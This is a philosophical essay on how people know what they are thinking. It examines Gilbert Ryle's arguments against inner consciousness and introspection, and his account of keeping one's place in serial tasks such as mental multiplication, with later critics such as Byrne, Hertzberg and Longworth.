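# Knowing One's Own Thoughts: Ability-Based and Source-Based Accounts in Ryle and After

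## The question, and the inner sources Ryle rejected

In philosophy, self-knowledge is a person's knowledge of their own mental states, such as what they feel, want, believe or are thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers since Descartes have believed that it differs markedly from knowledge of the outside world, but they agree on little about what makes it different. One part of the subject is how people know what they are thinking and how they are reasoning, rather than what sort of character they have. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle took up this question in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) while attacking Descartes's division of a person into a body and a separate mind. Much of the later debate goes back to his chapter on self-knowledge.

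Suppose someone is multiplying 24 by 17 in their head. A friend sees them staring at the wall and asks what they are doing. They answer at once, "Multiplying 24 by 17. I've got 240 and I'm doing the sevens." The friend could not have worked this out by looking. The person multiplying doesn't seem to have looked at anything either, and would probably be puzzled if the friend asked, "How do you know?" Yet nobody would treat the answer as a lucky guess, so what makes it knowledge?

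The multiplication is an episode that starts, goes on for a while and stops. Alex Byrne (2011), in *Knowing that I am Thinking*, uses "thinking" for mental activities of this kind, such as pondering, wondering and daydreaming. Belief is different, since people believe that 24 is an even number even while they are asleep or playing tennis. On Byrne's view, thinking that something is so entails believing it, but someone can believe it without thinking it at the time.

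This matters because a popular account of how people know their beliefs does not obviously carry over to episodes of thinking. Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that to say whether they think there will be a third world war, people must attend to the same facts as they would to say whether there will be one. Philosophers use the term transparency for answering a question about one's own mind by considering the world. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, ranks accounts built on transparency among the more promising of the last two decades. But while the person multiplying can learn what they believe the product to be by considering the numbers, they do not seem to learn in the same way that they are working it out now, or which step they have reached.

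Inner speech might be a more promising source. Fernyhough (2026), in *Inner Speech*, describes it as a silent conversation with the self that many people report. People often recite a number under their breath, or silently, to keep hold of it during a sum. The philosopher Wade Munroe, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) covers, argues that someone who does this has to interpret the sound, taking "six" to stand for the number six, before they can use it in the next step. It is disputed whether silent words are real speech, as Ryle thought, or only images of speech. Either way, the multiplier is aware of them and the friend is not.

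Philosophers call that difference between the two people peculiar access, and they distinguish it from privileged access. Byrne's *Introspection and Evidence* defines both terms. A person has peculiar access to their mental states if they have a way of finding out about them that works only in their own case. They have privileged access if the beliefs they reach in that way are more likely to amount to knowledge than other people's beliefs about those states. Privileged access is comparative, so it doesn't require much reliability. A novice astronomer who confuses Venus with the pole star is a poor judge of whether he is seeing a planet, but he is probably an even worse judge of whether the colleague next to him is seeing one, since she may have her eyes closed.

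Even if people know their own minds without evidence, that does not explain the second kind of access. Donald Davidson argued roughly that it does, because people who use no evidence cannot misread it. Byrne replies with the example of a clairvoyant whose predictions of horse races just come to him. The clairvoyant uses no evidence, and he might be wrong most of the time. Anyone who holds that the multiplier consulted nothing still has to explain why the multiplier is so likely to be right.

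### Source and ability

Someone who knows that it is raining can usually say how they know. They may have looked out of the window or seen a colleague come in wet. Many epistemologists assume that all knowledge likewise has some distinct basis on which the knower formed the belief. Bar-On and Ochs (2018), in *The Role of Inner Speech in Self-Knowledge*, call this assumption the Epistemic Basis Requirement. They reject it for knowledge of one's own present thoughts, but a philosopher who accepts it will ask what the multiplier's basis was.

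On source-based accounts, someone working out a multiplication knows what they are thinking by drawing on something distinct from the thinking. This source might be evidence, an inner sense that detects the thinking, or silent words that they overhear. In principle, they could do the multiplication without the source, and then they would not know that they were doing it.

On an ability-based account, knowing what one is thinking is part of the ability one exercises in thinking it, or is explained by that ability. To multiply 24 by 17 in their head, a person has to keep track of what they are multiplying and how far they have got. When the friend asks, the person puts into words what they were already using to do the calculation, without consulting anything further.

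The multiplier's blank look at "How do you know?" doesn't settle the matter in favour of ability, as a distinction of Byrne's shows. Knowledge is weakly baseless if the knower cannot say by what substantive means they got it, and strongly baseless if there was no such means. The blank look is evidence only of weak baselessness. A source-based theorist can accept it and add that the source operates unnoticed, for instance through an inference that the person isn't aware of making. An ability-based theorist who drops the basis requirement is aiming for something closer to strong baselessness. A source also need not be evidence. Byrne argues that if people had an inner sense, its deliverances would not rest on evidence, because there are no "appearances of appearances" for them to rest on. The inner sense would still be a substantive means of knowing, so an account that relied on it would be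 source-based.

Ryle did not use the terms "ability-based" or "source-based". Bar-On and Ochs take "ability-based" from Johannes Roessler, who in 2016 built an account of this type on Ryle's remarks about "serial operations", tasks whose later steps require the earlier ones. "Source-based" is a convenient term for the opposite, close to what they mean by an "evidential source". Lucy Campbell also uses the word "ability" in a neighbouring debate. The "Ability Account" she defends in *Self-knowledge, belief, ability (and agency?)* is a theory of knowledge in general, an alternative to treating knowledge as a kind of true belief.

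### Consciousness as an inner light

Before offering his own account, Ryle argues against two sources of self-knowledge that philosophers had long relied on. On the doctrine he attacks, a mind has a "twofold Privileged Access" to its own doings. It is constantly and involuntarily aware, through consciousness, of everything that goes on in it. It can also deliberately examine some of these goings-on through introspection, usually to answer a particular question. Both sources are supposed to be infallible. This is a much stronger claim than privileged access in Byrne's sense, which concerns only who is more likely to be right.

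Ryle's most radical objection is that these powers have nothing to reveal, since the private theatre in which mental events supposedly happen does not exist. This will not persuade someone who thinks mental events are real and happen in the brain. But Ryle also offers arguments that, as he points out, don't depend on this objection, and these are the ones that bear on the multiplier.

According to the doctrine, a person wondering about a puzzle is conscious of the wondering without a second act of attention, because the wondering makes itself known. Ryle compares this to phosphorescence, as in tropical sea-water that shows up by its own light. He suspects that the image came partly from Protestant talk of the "light" of private conscience, and partly from a new science that had discovered so much by optical means. He also thinks the image is misleading. Good light helps someone see a cheese-rind,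 but they still have to recognise it. Even if mental processes did glow, the person having them might mistake them for something else, and the glow would not explain how someone comes to know that they are doing multiplication.

Ryle next considers how people defend what they say. Asked to back up a claim, they reply that they saw or heard it, or that they remember seeing it. Asked whether they really believe or fear something, they never reply that they do because they are vividly conscious of doing so. Ryle argues that if consciousness were the ground of such claims, people ought ultimately to give this reply. He intends the argument only to be persuasive, and it is little more than that. People recognise a friend's face without being able to say which features they went by, and nobody concludes that they went by nothing. The argument is still stronger against the doctrine Ryle has in view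 than against source-based accounts in general, because people could easily fail to mention a hidden mechanism, but it would be odder for them never to mention a consciousness that is supposed to be always present and to reveal itself along with everything else.

The argument from error is simpler. If mental states made themselves known and awareness of them could not be mistaken, nobody could fail to recognise their own frame of mind. But people often do, so the doctrine is false. They think they know things that are false, deceive themselves about their motives, dream without knowing it, and sincerely deny being irritated when they plainly are.

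This argument works against the unrestricted doctrine, which hardly anyone now defends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge divides that doctrine into infallibility and omniscience. A person is infallible about their mental states if they cannot be mistaken in thinking that they are in one, and omniscient if being in a state is enough for knowing that they are in it. A single case can count against both. Suppose Kate trusts her mother, but her therapist persuades her that she doesn't. Kate then wrongly believes that she distrusts her mother, and she doesn't know that she trusts her.

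Defenders restrict the claim. One restriction is to cases where people use a method that only they can use, which excludes Kate, who relied on her therapist's word. Descartes added that even then people must take great care to claim no more than they are aware of. Others weaken omniscience, claiming only that someone in certain states has justification for believing that they are in them, whether or not they form the belief. The irritated person who denies being irritated could then have had good grounds for admitting it all along.

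Ryle's examples don't apply to these positions, and they don't quite apply to the person multiplying. Someone who thinks they know something false is partly mistaken about the world, and motives are not episodes of thinking. His examples of irritation and dreaming are closer, but none of his examples involves someone who is convinced they are multiplying when they are really doing something else.

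The best known of the arguments is a regress, and it needs setting out in steps.

1. Every mental process is one that its owner is conscious of while it occurs. On the doctrine, this is part of what "mental" means.
2. What someone is conscious of when they draw an inference differs from what the inference is about. The inference might be that each angle of this triangle is 60 degrees, because the triangle is equilateral. What the person is conscious of is that they are deducing one thing from another.
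3. So the awareness of inferring is a further element in the person's mental life. By the first step, they must be conscious of that too.

If the inference is M₀ and the awareness of it is M₁, then there has to be an M₂, an awareness of M₁, then an M₃, and so on. Ryle pictures the result as an infinite number of "onion-skins" around every mental process, however trivial. The only way out he sees is to allow that we are not conscious of the outermost skin. But then some mental elements are not conscious, and philosophers can no longer define the mental by consciousness.

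An inner-sense theorist can take that way out. D. M. Armstrong, William Lycan and Paul Churchland have all defended views on which people know some of their mental states through a faculty much like perception, directed inwards. These views don't require the faculty to detect each of its own operations. The multiplier can perceive that they are multiplying without perceiving that they perceive it, just as someone can see a hawk without seeing their own seeing. This means giving up the definition of "mental", but a theorist who wants to treat introspection as a natural mechanism has little need for that definition.

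Someone more attached to the inner light could instead resist the third step by saying that the awareness of inferring is also aware of itself, so no further awareness is needed. Ryle's point about the difference in subject matter does not rule this out, since one awareness might have two objects. But the defender would still have to explain how an awareness can be aware of itself, whereas the regress leaves the inner-sense theorist's position more or less unaffected.

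### Introspection as an inner look

Introspection, in the sense Ryle attacks, is something a person does occasionally and with attention. They examine one of their current mental states much as they might listen to a flute, except that they use no bodily organ, no one else can observe the same thing, and, on bolder versions of the view, they never misperceive it.

Ryle's main objection to introspection is that it would require divided attention. Someone who resolves to get up early is attending to the plan of getting up early, and to introspect the resolving, they would have to attend to that at the same time. He admits that this objection may not be decisive. People can hold conversations while driving, so perhaps attention can divide, or switch back and forth quickly enough to have the same effect. He relies instead on the observation that many people who are at first sure that they introspect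 become doubtful once they see that it would mean attending to two things at once.

Ryle also argues that there must be some limit to how many things a person can attend to at once. An act of introspection that reached this limit could not itself be introspected, so if people know about such acts, they know about them in some other way. And if self-knowledge doesn't always rest on introspection, Ryle says, we may question whether it ever does.

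That last step is weak. People know about some cities without having seen them, but that is no reason to doubt that they know about others by sight. The earlier part of the argument is better, but it applies only to deliberate scrutiny. Maja Spener, whose 2024 work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, distinguishes inner attention, which is deliberate, from inner apprehension, which is a passive awareness of one's experiences, and from recollection of experiences just past. The divided-attention argument is a problem for inner attention. It would not apply to a mechanism that registers what a person is doing while leaving their attention on the sum.

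If someone defends attentive introspection by appealing to passive awareness, Ryle can reply that they have moved to the other half of the twofold doctrine, which he has already argued against. But those arguments were against an awareness that is constant and never wrong, not a passive awareness that comes and goes and is sometimes wrong.

Ryle takes another objection from Hume. Scientific observation requires calm, and nobody is calm while panicking, furious or convulsed with laughter, so people can study these states only afterwards. Ryle adds that we are no worse informed about panic than about other states of mind, and he infers that if looking back is good enough for panic, it may be good enough for the others.

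The premise that observation requires coolness is true of scientific observers, but it is less clear that a person must be cool merely to notice that they are panicking. Even if they must, the argument covers only violent states, not calm ones such as doing a sum in one's head. The extension to everything else supports the conclusion that we could manage without introspection, but leaves open whether we do.

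Ryle's remaining complaint is that introspection has failed to settle disputes. Psychologists who relied on it gave conflicting reports and accused one another, often justly, of finding just what their theories had led them to expect. Philosophers still argued over whether there are acts of will. If introspection worked as claimed, he says, they could settle this as easily as whether the larder smells of onions. This is a fair point against a faculty that never errs, but its force against a fallible one depends on the question at issue. Whether there are special acts of will is a theoretical matter on which observers might well disagree, while the multiplier reports something much more modest.

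### What Ryle keeps

These objections leave room for other sources of self-knowledge, as Ryle recognised. He held that people find out about themselves, in principle, by the same methods they use to find out about others, and that the two cases differ only in degree. For example, people have more material about themselves but find it harder to be neutral. Some of that material is silent talk. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Peter Carruthers's *The Opacity of Mind* points out that Ryle allowed that a person can learn what they are thinking from their own "silent soliloquy", much as they learn what others think from hearing them speak. Jorba's *Do we know what we think before saying it to ourselves?* traces many current views to this remark about eavesdropping on oneself.

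Ryle also accepts that people usually know what they are doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* stresses that he accepts the privacy of dreams and silent musings, and that he thinks people can generally give a correct account of what they have been doing or feeling. On his view, such knowledge takes a readiness to say what one is doing when the occasion arises, rather than an inner light or constant monitoring.

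Ryle explains that readiness partly by memory. Much of the time, he writes, he keeps "some sort of log or score of what occupies me", so that if someone asked him what he had just been hearing, picturing or saying, he could usually tell them. Unlike consciousness as the doctrine describes it, the log yields reports in the past tense, and having it means being able to report, without having to report or recall all the time. Ryle avoids requiring constant recall because it would start a regress of its own. Someone who woke to a knock on the door would recall the knock, then recall recalling it, and so on, and would have no attention left for anything that happened next.

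When people actually use the log, they are retrospecting, and Ryle thinks this is a good part of what they mean by introspecting. Someone "catches" themselves daydreaming shortly after the daydream has begun, just as they catch themselves humming after the first few notes. Because retrospection comes afterwards, it doesn't require them to attend to two things at once, and it works for panic and fury too. It has no special connection with private events, since a person can recall calculations they did on the blotter as well as those they did in their head.

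Retrospection is also fallible, and more limited than introspection was meant to be. Memories fade, and carelessness or bias can distort even very recent ones. Even a vivid memory may leave a person unsure what it is a memory of. In Ryle's example, someone clearly remembers a twinge from yesterday but may not know whether it was compassion or guilt.

Retrospection is itself a source, though an ordinary one, and it explains part of what the multiplier said. They could report having got to 240 because they remembered getting there. But Ryle does not explain in these pages how such memories are formed. If the multiplier remembers doing the tens only because they noticed themselves doing them, then the noticing still needs an explanation. Ryle could reply that no separate act of noticing is necessary, because someone who did the tens with their mind on the job can say so afterwards. I think that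 is the better reading of him, but it makes the memory depend on how the person did the sum, which is close to an ability-based account.

When the friend asked what the multiplier was doing, the multiplier answered, "I'm doing the sevens", and could have added that they would then have to add the two results. A log of the last few seconds would contain the 240 but not the addition, which the multiplier hadn't done yet.

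## Ryle on serial operations and knowing what one is doing

Someone halfway through a sum usually knows what they are about to do as well as what they have done. Ryle approaches this knowledge through cases in which people lack it. A person doing a crossword comes to an anagram and, after a pause, gets the answer. They weren't aware of shuffling letters or following any method. They may even say they were thinking about another clue, and the answer surprises them a little. But the answer is correct, and they may solve several more anagrams this way, so luck doesn't explain it. Ryle counts this as an intelligent operation that the person did not know they were carrying out. Impromptu jokes often surprise the joker in the same way.

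Usually there is no such surprise. People who catch themselves whistling or planning something say that they knew they were doing it all along. Ryle asks what this adds to the plain statement that they did it. It doesn't seem to add that, while they whistled, it dawned on them once or repeatedly that they were whistling, because people don't ordinarily remember this happening, even when they are quite sure that they knew. If it did happen, we could ask whether the whistler knew about each dawning too, which would start a regress like the one Ryle found in the inner light.

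### Readiness without forecasts

Not being surprised by something often amounts to having expected it, so Ryle next considers expecting. Sometimes "she expected rain" means that she considered whether it would rain and concluded that it would, and then it makes sense to ask when she did this. But a gardener can expect rain all afternoon without making any forecasts. He leaves the watering-can in the shed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings.

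Ryle thinks that to expect rain as the gardener does is to be prepared for it, and that warning people about it is one of the preparations. Someone might object that the gardener must be constantly thinking that it will rain, since otherwise he wouldn't bother with the coat. Ryle replies by asking when the gardener told himself that it was going to rain, and whether he was still expecting rain in between. Clearly he was, so the expecting can't consist in the forecasts. Ryle thinks the gardener mentions rain now and then because he has been expecting it all along.

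This is a good argument against the idea that expecting is a string of conscious thoughts. The gardener could still have a standing belief that it will rain, which would last through the intervals between such thoughts. Ryle doesn't object to this, because he treats belief as a tendency to act, talk and feel in certain ways. He rejects the assumption that the belief has to occur to the gardener as a thought before it can affect the gardening.

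### Keeping one's place in a task

In a serial operation the later steps require the earlier ones. Sometimes the earlier steps are a means to the later ones, as when people lay the table in order to have a meal. But people don't eat the first course in order to eat the second, or start humming a tune in order to finish it. Some serial operations have no natural divisions, though it still makes sense to say that someone broke off halfway. Serial operations can be as short as uttering a sentence or as long as giving a course of lectures.

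Anyone who carries out such a task with some degree of heed, which is Ryle's word for having one's mind on the job, must in some sense have in mind what they have done and what they have still to do. Ryle accepts that people often make a plan at the start and keep consulting it, but he argues that this can't be the basic explanation of how they keep track. Making a plan and consulting it are themselves serial operations, and a person has to keep their place in a plan in order to use it. If keeping one's place always required a plan, then using the first plan would require a second, using the second would require a third, and so on, so nobody could ever get started.

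Even if something stopped the regress, the plan would not explain how people know what to do between the times they consult it. Nor would it explain how they know which part of it to look at, or whether what they are now doing matches it. Someone who multiplies with "times 20, times 4, add" written on a card still has to know which of the three steps they have reached.

Ryle says much the same about memory. By the eighteenth word of a sentence, a speaker hasn't forgotten how it began, but they can't have silently repeated all the earlier words before each new one. There would be no time, and they could lose their place in the repeating too. "Bearing in mind is not recalling", he writes, but it makes recalling possible. So the log Ryle says he keeps of his recent doings depends on bearing in mind, since people can look back over what they did only if they kept it in mind while doing it.

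The regress is a good argument against treating plan-consulting as an intelligent act that explains all other intelligent acts. It doesn't rule out a brain mechanism that tracks how far someone has got without anyone consulting it. In *Acting automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) objects to one version of this idea, on which people who do something with ease run through the steps in thought too fast to notice. He calls these supposed thoughts arbitrary because nobody experiences them and nothing shows that the task requires them. His objection seems hasty, since psychologists can find evidence of unnoticed processes in how long people take and what mistakes they make.

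But an ability-based theorist can accept a register of progress. A source, in the sense that matters here, is something the multiplier could do the sum without, so the register, which they need to do the sum, is not a source. A source-based theorist would have to add that a further process reads the register and produces the report.

### The argument applied to a sum

Ryle himself thinks people have the stages of a task in mind by being ready for them. His reasoning, which he doesn't set out in premises, goes roughly as follows.

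1. Anyone who carries out a serial operation with some heed must, at each stage, have in mind what they have done and what they are to do next.
2. This can't consist in consulting a plan, repeating the earlier steps or noticing oneself at work. Each of these either requires the person to have kept their place already, or leaves intervals in which nothing would keep it for them.
3. So, at bottom, it consists in being ready to take each step when the one before it is complete.
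4. Someone who is ready to take the next step is also ready to say what they are doing and what they would have gone on to do.
5. To be ready in both ways is to be alive to what one is doing, and this is what people mean when they say that they knew at the time what they were doing.
6. So anyone who carries out a serial operation with some heed knows what they are doing, without a second process that monitors the first.

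Suppose someone works out 17 × 24 by multiplying 17 by 20, then 17 by 4, and adding the results.

| Point reached | What they have kept track of | What they are ready to do | What they are ready to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | The task is 17 × 24, split into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 | Work out 17 × 20 | What they are working out, and which part comes first |
| 17 × 20 = 340 | 340 is the result for the 20, and the 4 is still to come | Work out 17 × 4 while holding on to 340 | What the 340 is, and what they would have done next if nobody had interrupted |
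| 17 × 4 = 68 | Both results, and that there is no more multiplying to do | Add 68 to 340 | Why they are adding, and why these two numbers |
| 340 + 68 = 408 | The total includes both parts | Stop, or check the result | How they got 408 |

Keeping track takes more than remembering the right number. Someone who remembered 340 but forgot what it was the result of might multiply 17 by 20 again, or add 4. The multiplier must keep 340 in mind as the result of the part they have finished to be ready for the next step. This makes the fourth premise look plausible, because "that's the twenties, I've still got the fours to do" seems to describe exactly what they need to carry on.

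Ryle separates trying from achieving. He expects people to be able to say without research what they have been doing, but not necessarily whether they have succeeded. If the multiplier thinks that 17 × 4 is 58, they will get 398 and be wrong about the product, but they will still be right that they were multiplying 17 by 24. They might also be surprised by how large the answer is, but they won't be surprised that they arrived at one.

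Ryle concludes that doing a sum and being aware of doing it are not two processes. Jackson (2019), in *Gilbert Ryle's adverbialism*, takes this to be Ryle's general approach to the mind. On her reading, an action is behaviour performed in a certain manner, and a description that leaves out the manner is incomplete. "He tripped", for example, could describe a clown tripping cleverly or a passer-by tripping clumsily. In the same way, multiplying with one's mind on it is a manner of multiplying. Ryle supports this view by pointing out that someone who hums while walking can stop either and continue the other, but nobody can stop reading and keep paying attention to their reading.

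That is a reasonable argument against treating attention as a separate activity. It less clearly settles the question of self-knowledge, because a thing can be distinct from another and still be unable to exist without it, as a shadow is distinct from the person who casts it.

Ryle also argues from cases where people are unprepared for what they do. When they make an unpremeditated joke or act on the spur of the moment, they don't know at the time what they are doing. He claims that their lack of preparation and their ignorance are "the same thing, differently expressed," and that neither causes the other.

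This fits the joke quite well, but with sudden acts Ryle seems to conflate two kinds of ignorance. He says that the agent doesn't know how they came to do the act, and then treats this as not knowing what they were doing. Someone who catches a cup as it falls off the table is unprepared and may have no idea how they managed it, but they probably know that they are catching a cup. The crossword solver, too, knows that they are doing a crossword. So an unprepared person may know what they are doing even if they don't know how they did it.

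### From doing to saying

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Premises one to three concern what someone must be ready to do to get through the sum, and none of them mentions talking. Ryle writes that the agent is ready to perform step three when step two is complete, and then adds "and, what goes with this," that the agent is ready to tell themselves or the world what they would have gone on to do. He gives no argument at that point for thinking the two go together.

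A little later he says that the ability to announce what one is doing is part of what "being alive to what he is doing" means. If so, it is true by definition that nobody could be alive to a task and unable to say what it was. But the regress shows at most that a heedful multiplier is ready to go on. We still need a reason to believe that anyone who is ready to go on is alive to the sum in this fuller sense.

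Ryle comes closer to giving a reason in an earlier chapter, on heed. Adults teach children to do things while the children are doing them, with instructions, rebukes and encouragement. Following the coaching is part of trying to do the task, so it doesn't distract the child. In time, the child learns to be their own coach. Ryle compares a trained person to a referee who blows the whistle only when the game requires it but is always ready to. A referee who is ready to give a ruling is also ready to give a report if journalists ask for one, and has to change only his tone of voice. So people have to do "not research, but re-wording" when they go from instructing themselves to informing others.

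If the multiplier was ready to tell themselves "now the fours", they need only re-word it slightly to tell a friend that they are on the fours. The explanation also predicts where the link will be weak. Ryle accepts that people can't coach themselves much in making up jokes or composing lyrics, and that they can't tell others much about how they do it either.

The explanation is attractive, but the referee is an awkward example. He knows what to rule because he has been watching the game, so his rulings rest on observation even if reporting them takes no more of it. Ryle has shown how someone might get from an instruction to a report, but not how they knew which instruction to give. For the multiplier, he can answer that it was up to them to decide what came next, and that people can know what they have decided without observation. This is close to what Elizabeth Anscombe later called practical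 knowledge, an agent's knowledge of what they are intentionally doing.

If the link comes from coaching, people may have learned it badly or not at all. Ryle writes that people who pay heed to what they are doing can tell others about it, provided that they have "learned the arts of telling". He describes a boy doing arithmetic who is alive to it "in the most primitive way". The boy doesn't forget the earlier stages, bears in mind the rules of multiplication, and isn't surprised to arrive at a solution. But Ryle adds that a boy who can only just do a simple sum probably can't yet "state precisely what he is doing" or give his reasons for each step. He also says that many boys can do long division without being able to describe or justify the operations.

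Taken strictly, this contradicts the claim that being alive to a task includes being able to announce it. How serious the contradiction is depends largely on what "precisely" means. Asked in the middle of 17 × 24, such a boy could probably say that he was doing his sum, and perhaps that 340 was "the first bit", but he couldn't explain why it is legitimate to multiply by 20 and by 4 separately. Ryle thinks that this inarticulate knowledge shades into the knowledge of the boy who checks his results, and eventually into that of a professional examiner.

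So the fourth premise needs weakening. Someone who can carry out a heedful serial operation, and who has learned to talk about such things, can usually say what task they are doing and roughly how far they have got. They may be much worse at saying what method they are using, and worse still at saying why it works. A defender of Ryle can add that the boy's ability is immature, and that the fully developed ability to do sums includes being able to explain them. But that makes the ability to explain sums part of a good education in arithmetic, and someone might get every answer right without that ability.

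### Habit and skilled routine

Adults are a harder test because they can already talk. Ryle contrasts heedful action with habit. Someone who acts from sheer habit isn't taking care or trying to improve, and may afterwards be unaware of having acted. Ryle says that after the toddling age we walk on pavements without minding our steps.

Hertzberg argues that Ryle fails to distinguish two ways of acting automatically. Sometimes "automatically" explains a mistake, as when someone drops their briefcase in the bin and carries the rubbish to work. It can also explain a success, as when a man drives through London traffic while deep in conversation about Kant's categories. It would be odd to complain that the driver took no care, since saying he didn't need to is a form of praise. Hertzberg concludes that we shouldn't sort actions into the attentive and the automatic, because most of what people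 do has an automatic aspect.

This matters for the fourth premise because driving across a city is a serial operation. The driver can't take the third turning without having taken the second, and he takes each one correctly. Yet if a passenger asks which street they are in, he may have to look before he can answer. In that case, he was ready to take the next turning but not to say where he had got to.

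Ryle could reply that the driver wasn't paying heed, so the argument doesn't apply to him. But the driver still kept his place in the route, so this reply implies that people can do that without heed, and that being ready for the next step does not by itself make them alive to what they are doing. Ryle could instead say that heed comes in degrees, as he does elsewhere, and that the driver paid a little. That is probably true, and Hertzberg notes that people can very often say afterwards how they did something more or less automatically, but the fourth premise claims more than a strong tendency.

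Sleepwalkers are a more extreme case. Some climb onto the roof, or get into a car and drive off. Löwenstein (2017), in *Know-how as Competence*, argues that they are using the same skills they use when awake, though less reliably and without being aware of what they do. Ryle also mentions sleepwalkers, but as people who might go through the right motions mechanically. Löwenstein thinks Ryle makes this mistake because he won't allow skills to operate automatically. Löwenstein still regards the sleepwalker's performance as derivative, because people acquire such skills while awake and can't practise them while asleep. He thinks people who exercise a skill are normally aware of what they are doing.

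If Löwenstein is right, the two kinds of readiness usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. The anagram discussed earlier may be an example. Ryle insists that solving it was an intelligent operation, and the solver could do it again and again. If their mind went through a series of rearrangements, each ruling out some possibilities for the next, they carried out a serial operation without being alive to it. Ryle doesn't say whether this happened. Psychologists have since studied such sudden solutions experimentally.

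There may be small gaps of the same sort in the calculation. After reaching 340, the multiplier gets 68 for 17 × 4. They may not know whether they remembered it or added 40 and 28, even though they are quite clear that they were multiplying by 4. People seem to know what they are doing down to a level of detail that varies with the person and the task, below which practice has made the steps automatic.

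Readiness to tell is also hard to test, because telling disrupts the activity. Löwenstein discusses Hubert Dreyfus's example of the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch, who began to think about the mechanics of his throw. After that he often threw easy balls wildly, though he still played brilliantly when he had no time to think. Ryle expects something like this, since he says that a whistler's concentration would break each time they announced what they were whistling. He claims only that they could have announced it. But we find out whether someone could have said what they were doing by asking them, which interrupts them, and they may then work out the answer by looking back over the last few seconds.

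### Whether readiness is knowledge

Even if the multiplier is ready both to do the fours and to say so, that doesn't settle whether they know that they have done the twenties. The gardener is just as ready for rain on afternoons when it stays dry, so being ready for something isn't the same as knowing that it will happen.

Ryle's general remarks about knowledge provide the materials for an answer. He calls "know" a capacity verb, used of people who can get things right, whereas "believe" is a tendency verb that implies no such success. A skater will keep to the edge whether he believes or knows that the ice is thin, but Ryle says that "because he knows" gives a different sort of explanation from "because he believes".

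In *Knowledge as a Capacity*, Longworth (2025) develops this using John Hyman's and Michael Kremer's readings of Ryle, on which knowing a fact is being able to act, think or feel in the light of it. Longworth gives an example from Jennifer Hornsby. Edmund keeps to the edge of a pond because a friend has told him that the ice in the middle is thin. The friend didn't know whether it was and only wanted to keep him away, but the ice happens to be thin. Edmund acts on a true belief, but he can't be said to keep to the edge because the ice is thin, since that would require him to know that it is.

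Applying this to the sum gives Ryle a better argument than he states. If the multiplier moves on to the fours in the light of the fact that they have done the twenties, then they know that they have done the twenties. The argument also shows why readiness alone is not enough for knowledge. Suppose the multiplier got distracted before doing any multiplication, and the number 340 came into their head from a bus timetable. They take it for the result of 17 × 20 and go on to the fours. They are fully ready to continue, and 340 is the right number, but they don't know that they have done the twenties, because they haven't done them.

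To know that it's time for the fours, the multiplier needs to know that they have already worked out 17 × 20, which is a fact about what they have done. Facts about numbers aren't enough, even though Ryle himself says that the boy is thinking about numbers, and not about thinking about numbers. The product was 340 before the multiplier started, so they can't tell from that fact that it's time to move on.

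A sceptic can reply better by using Longworth's distinction between a fact that explains what someone does and a fact that is their reason for doing it. If Edmund stops skating because he is drunk, the drink may simply have made him unable to skate, whether or not he knows he is drunk. Perhaps getting 340 sets off the multiplier's next step as one turning sets off the next for the driver, in which case the multiplier needn't know anything about their progress. This seems less likely when they are working carefully, since they could decide to check the 340 first or leave the sum unfinished, but it may be what happens in a well-worn routine. So the argument supports self-knowledge in the same cases where people seem ready to speak, but not where they act out of habit.

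Longworth compares Ryle with John Cook Wilson, an Oxford philosopher of the previous generation. For Cook Wilson, to know a fact is to be able to apprehend it, which is roughly to bring it consciously to mind. On both views, anyone who can act in the light of a fact knows it, but the views differ on whether knowing the fact consists in that ability. Cook Wilson could say that people have one capacity to bring facts to mind and other capacities that use those facts, much as sight guides action without being a capacity to act. Longworth finds nothing in Ryle that decides between the two views.

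The argument about the multiplier relies only on the point of agreement, so this stalemate doesn't affect it. But Longworth also suggests that people can act in the light of a fact only if they are consciously aware of it. Someone who knows a fact but can't recall it at the moment can't act on it as a reason. If that is right, the multiplier who goes on to the fours for a reason is aware of having done the twenties, which would explain why they can say so. This would support the fourth premise, but it would be a problem for Ryle, who hoped to explain such knowledge without special conscious events. The regress wouldn't return, because the multiplier would be aware of where they had got to in the sum without also having to be aware of that awareness.

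Longworth's companion paper, *Gilbert Ryle as a Fidgetty Cook Wilsonian* (2025), traces how Ryle came to reject Cook Wilson's view. As late as 1945, Ryle was willing to say that an intelligent reasoner "is knowing rules of inference" while reasoning. By 1949 he held that "know" stands for abilities to do many different kinds of thing, and that theorists who look for one characteristic act of knowing are mistaken.

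Longworth replies that a disposition can show itself in many ways and still be basically a disposition to do one thing. A hard object rings when struck and hurts people who walk into it, both because it resists deformation. If knowledge is like hardness, something basic might explain why people who are ready to go on are usually also ready to tell. If knowledge is only a collection of abilities, "what goes with this" describes two abilities that tend to occur together but doesn't explain why they do.

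### Speakers and listeners

Suppose the multiplier works aloud while a friend listens. Ryle holds that the friend can be alive to what the multiplier is doing in almost the same way as the multiplier. The friend doesn't forget what has been said, but doesn't have to keep recalling it, and is also partly prepared for what comes next. Having heard that seventeen twenties are 340 and four seventeens are 68, the friend expects an addition, and would notice if the multiplier gave the total as 418 instead of 408.

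Ryle accepts that what a speaker says often surprises listeners but seldom the speaker, and that listeners may find it hard to follow an argument that the speaker follows easily. But he calls these differences of degree. A man's conversation puzzles his wife less than it did when they were engaged, and close colleagues have less to explain to each other than to their new pupils. Ryle says the speaker is much better placed to know facts that the listener could also come to know.

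The examples show that listeners can improve a great deal, but one of the differences Ryle mentions doesn't look like a matter of degree. The speaker intends to say certain things, while the listener can only anticipate them, however well they know the speaker. If the friend expects the multiplier to add next, but the multiplier decides to check the 340 first, the friend's prediction was wrong. But if the multiplier means to add and subtracts by a slip, the mistake is in the subtracting, not in the intention.

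The friend knows what the multiplier is doing by hearing, which is a source. If the multiplier's knowledge is of the same kind and merely better, it seems that the multiplier should also know by hearing, but the account of readiness was supposed to show that they don't have to. Ryle could answer that he is comparing what the two people know, not how they know it. That would be enough for his argument against Descartes, and it would leave the multiplier with a way of knowing that the friend lacks. But it is hard to reconcile with his view that people find out about themselves in much the same way as they find out about others. And if the multiplier does the rest of the sum silently, the friend has almost no evidence, and only the multiplier could still be listening.

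## Overheard inner speech as a source of self-knowledge

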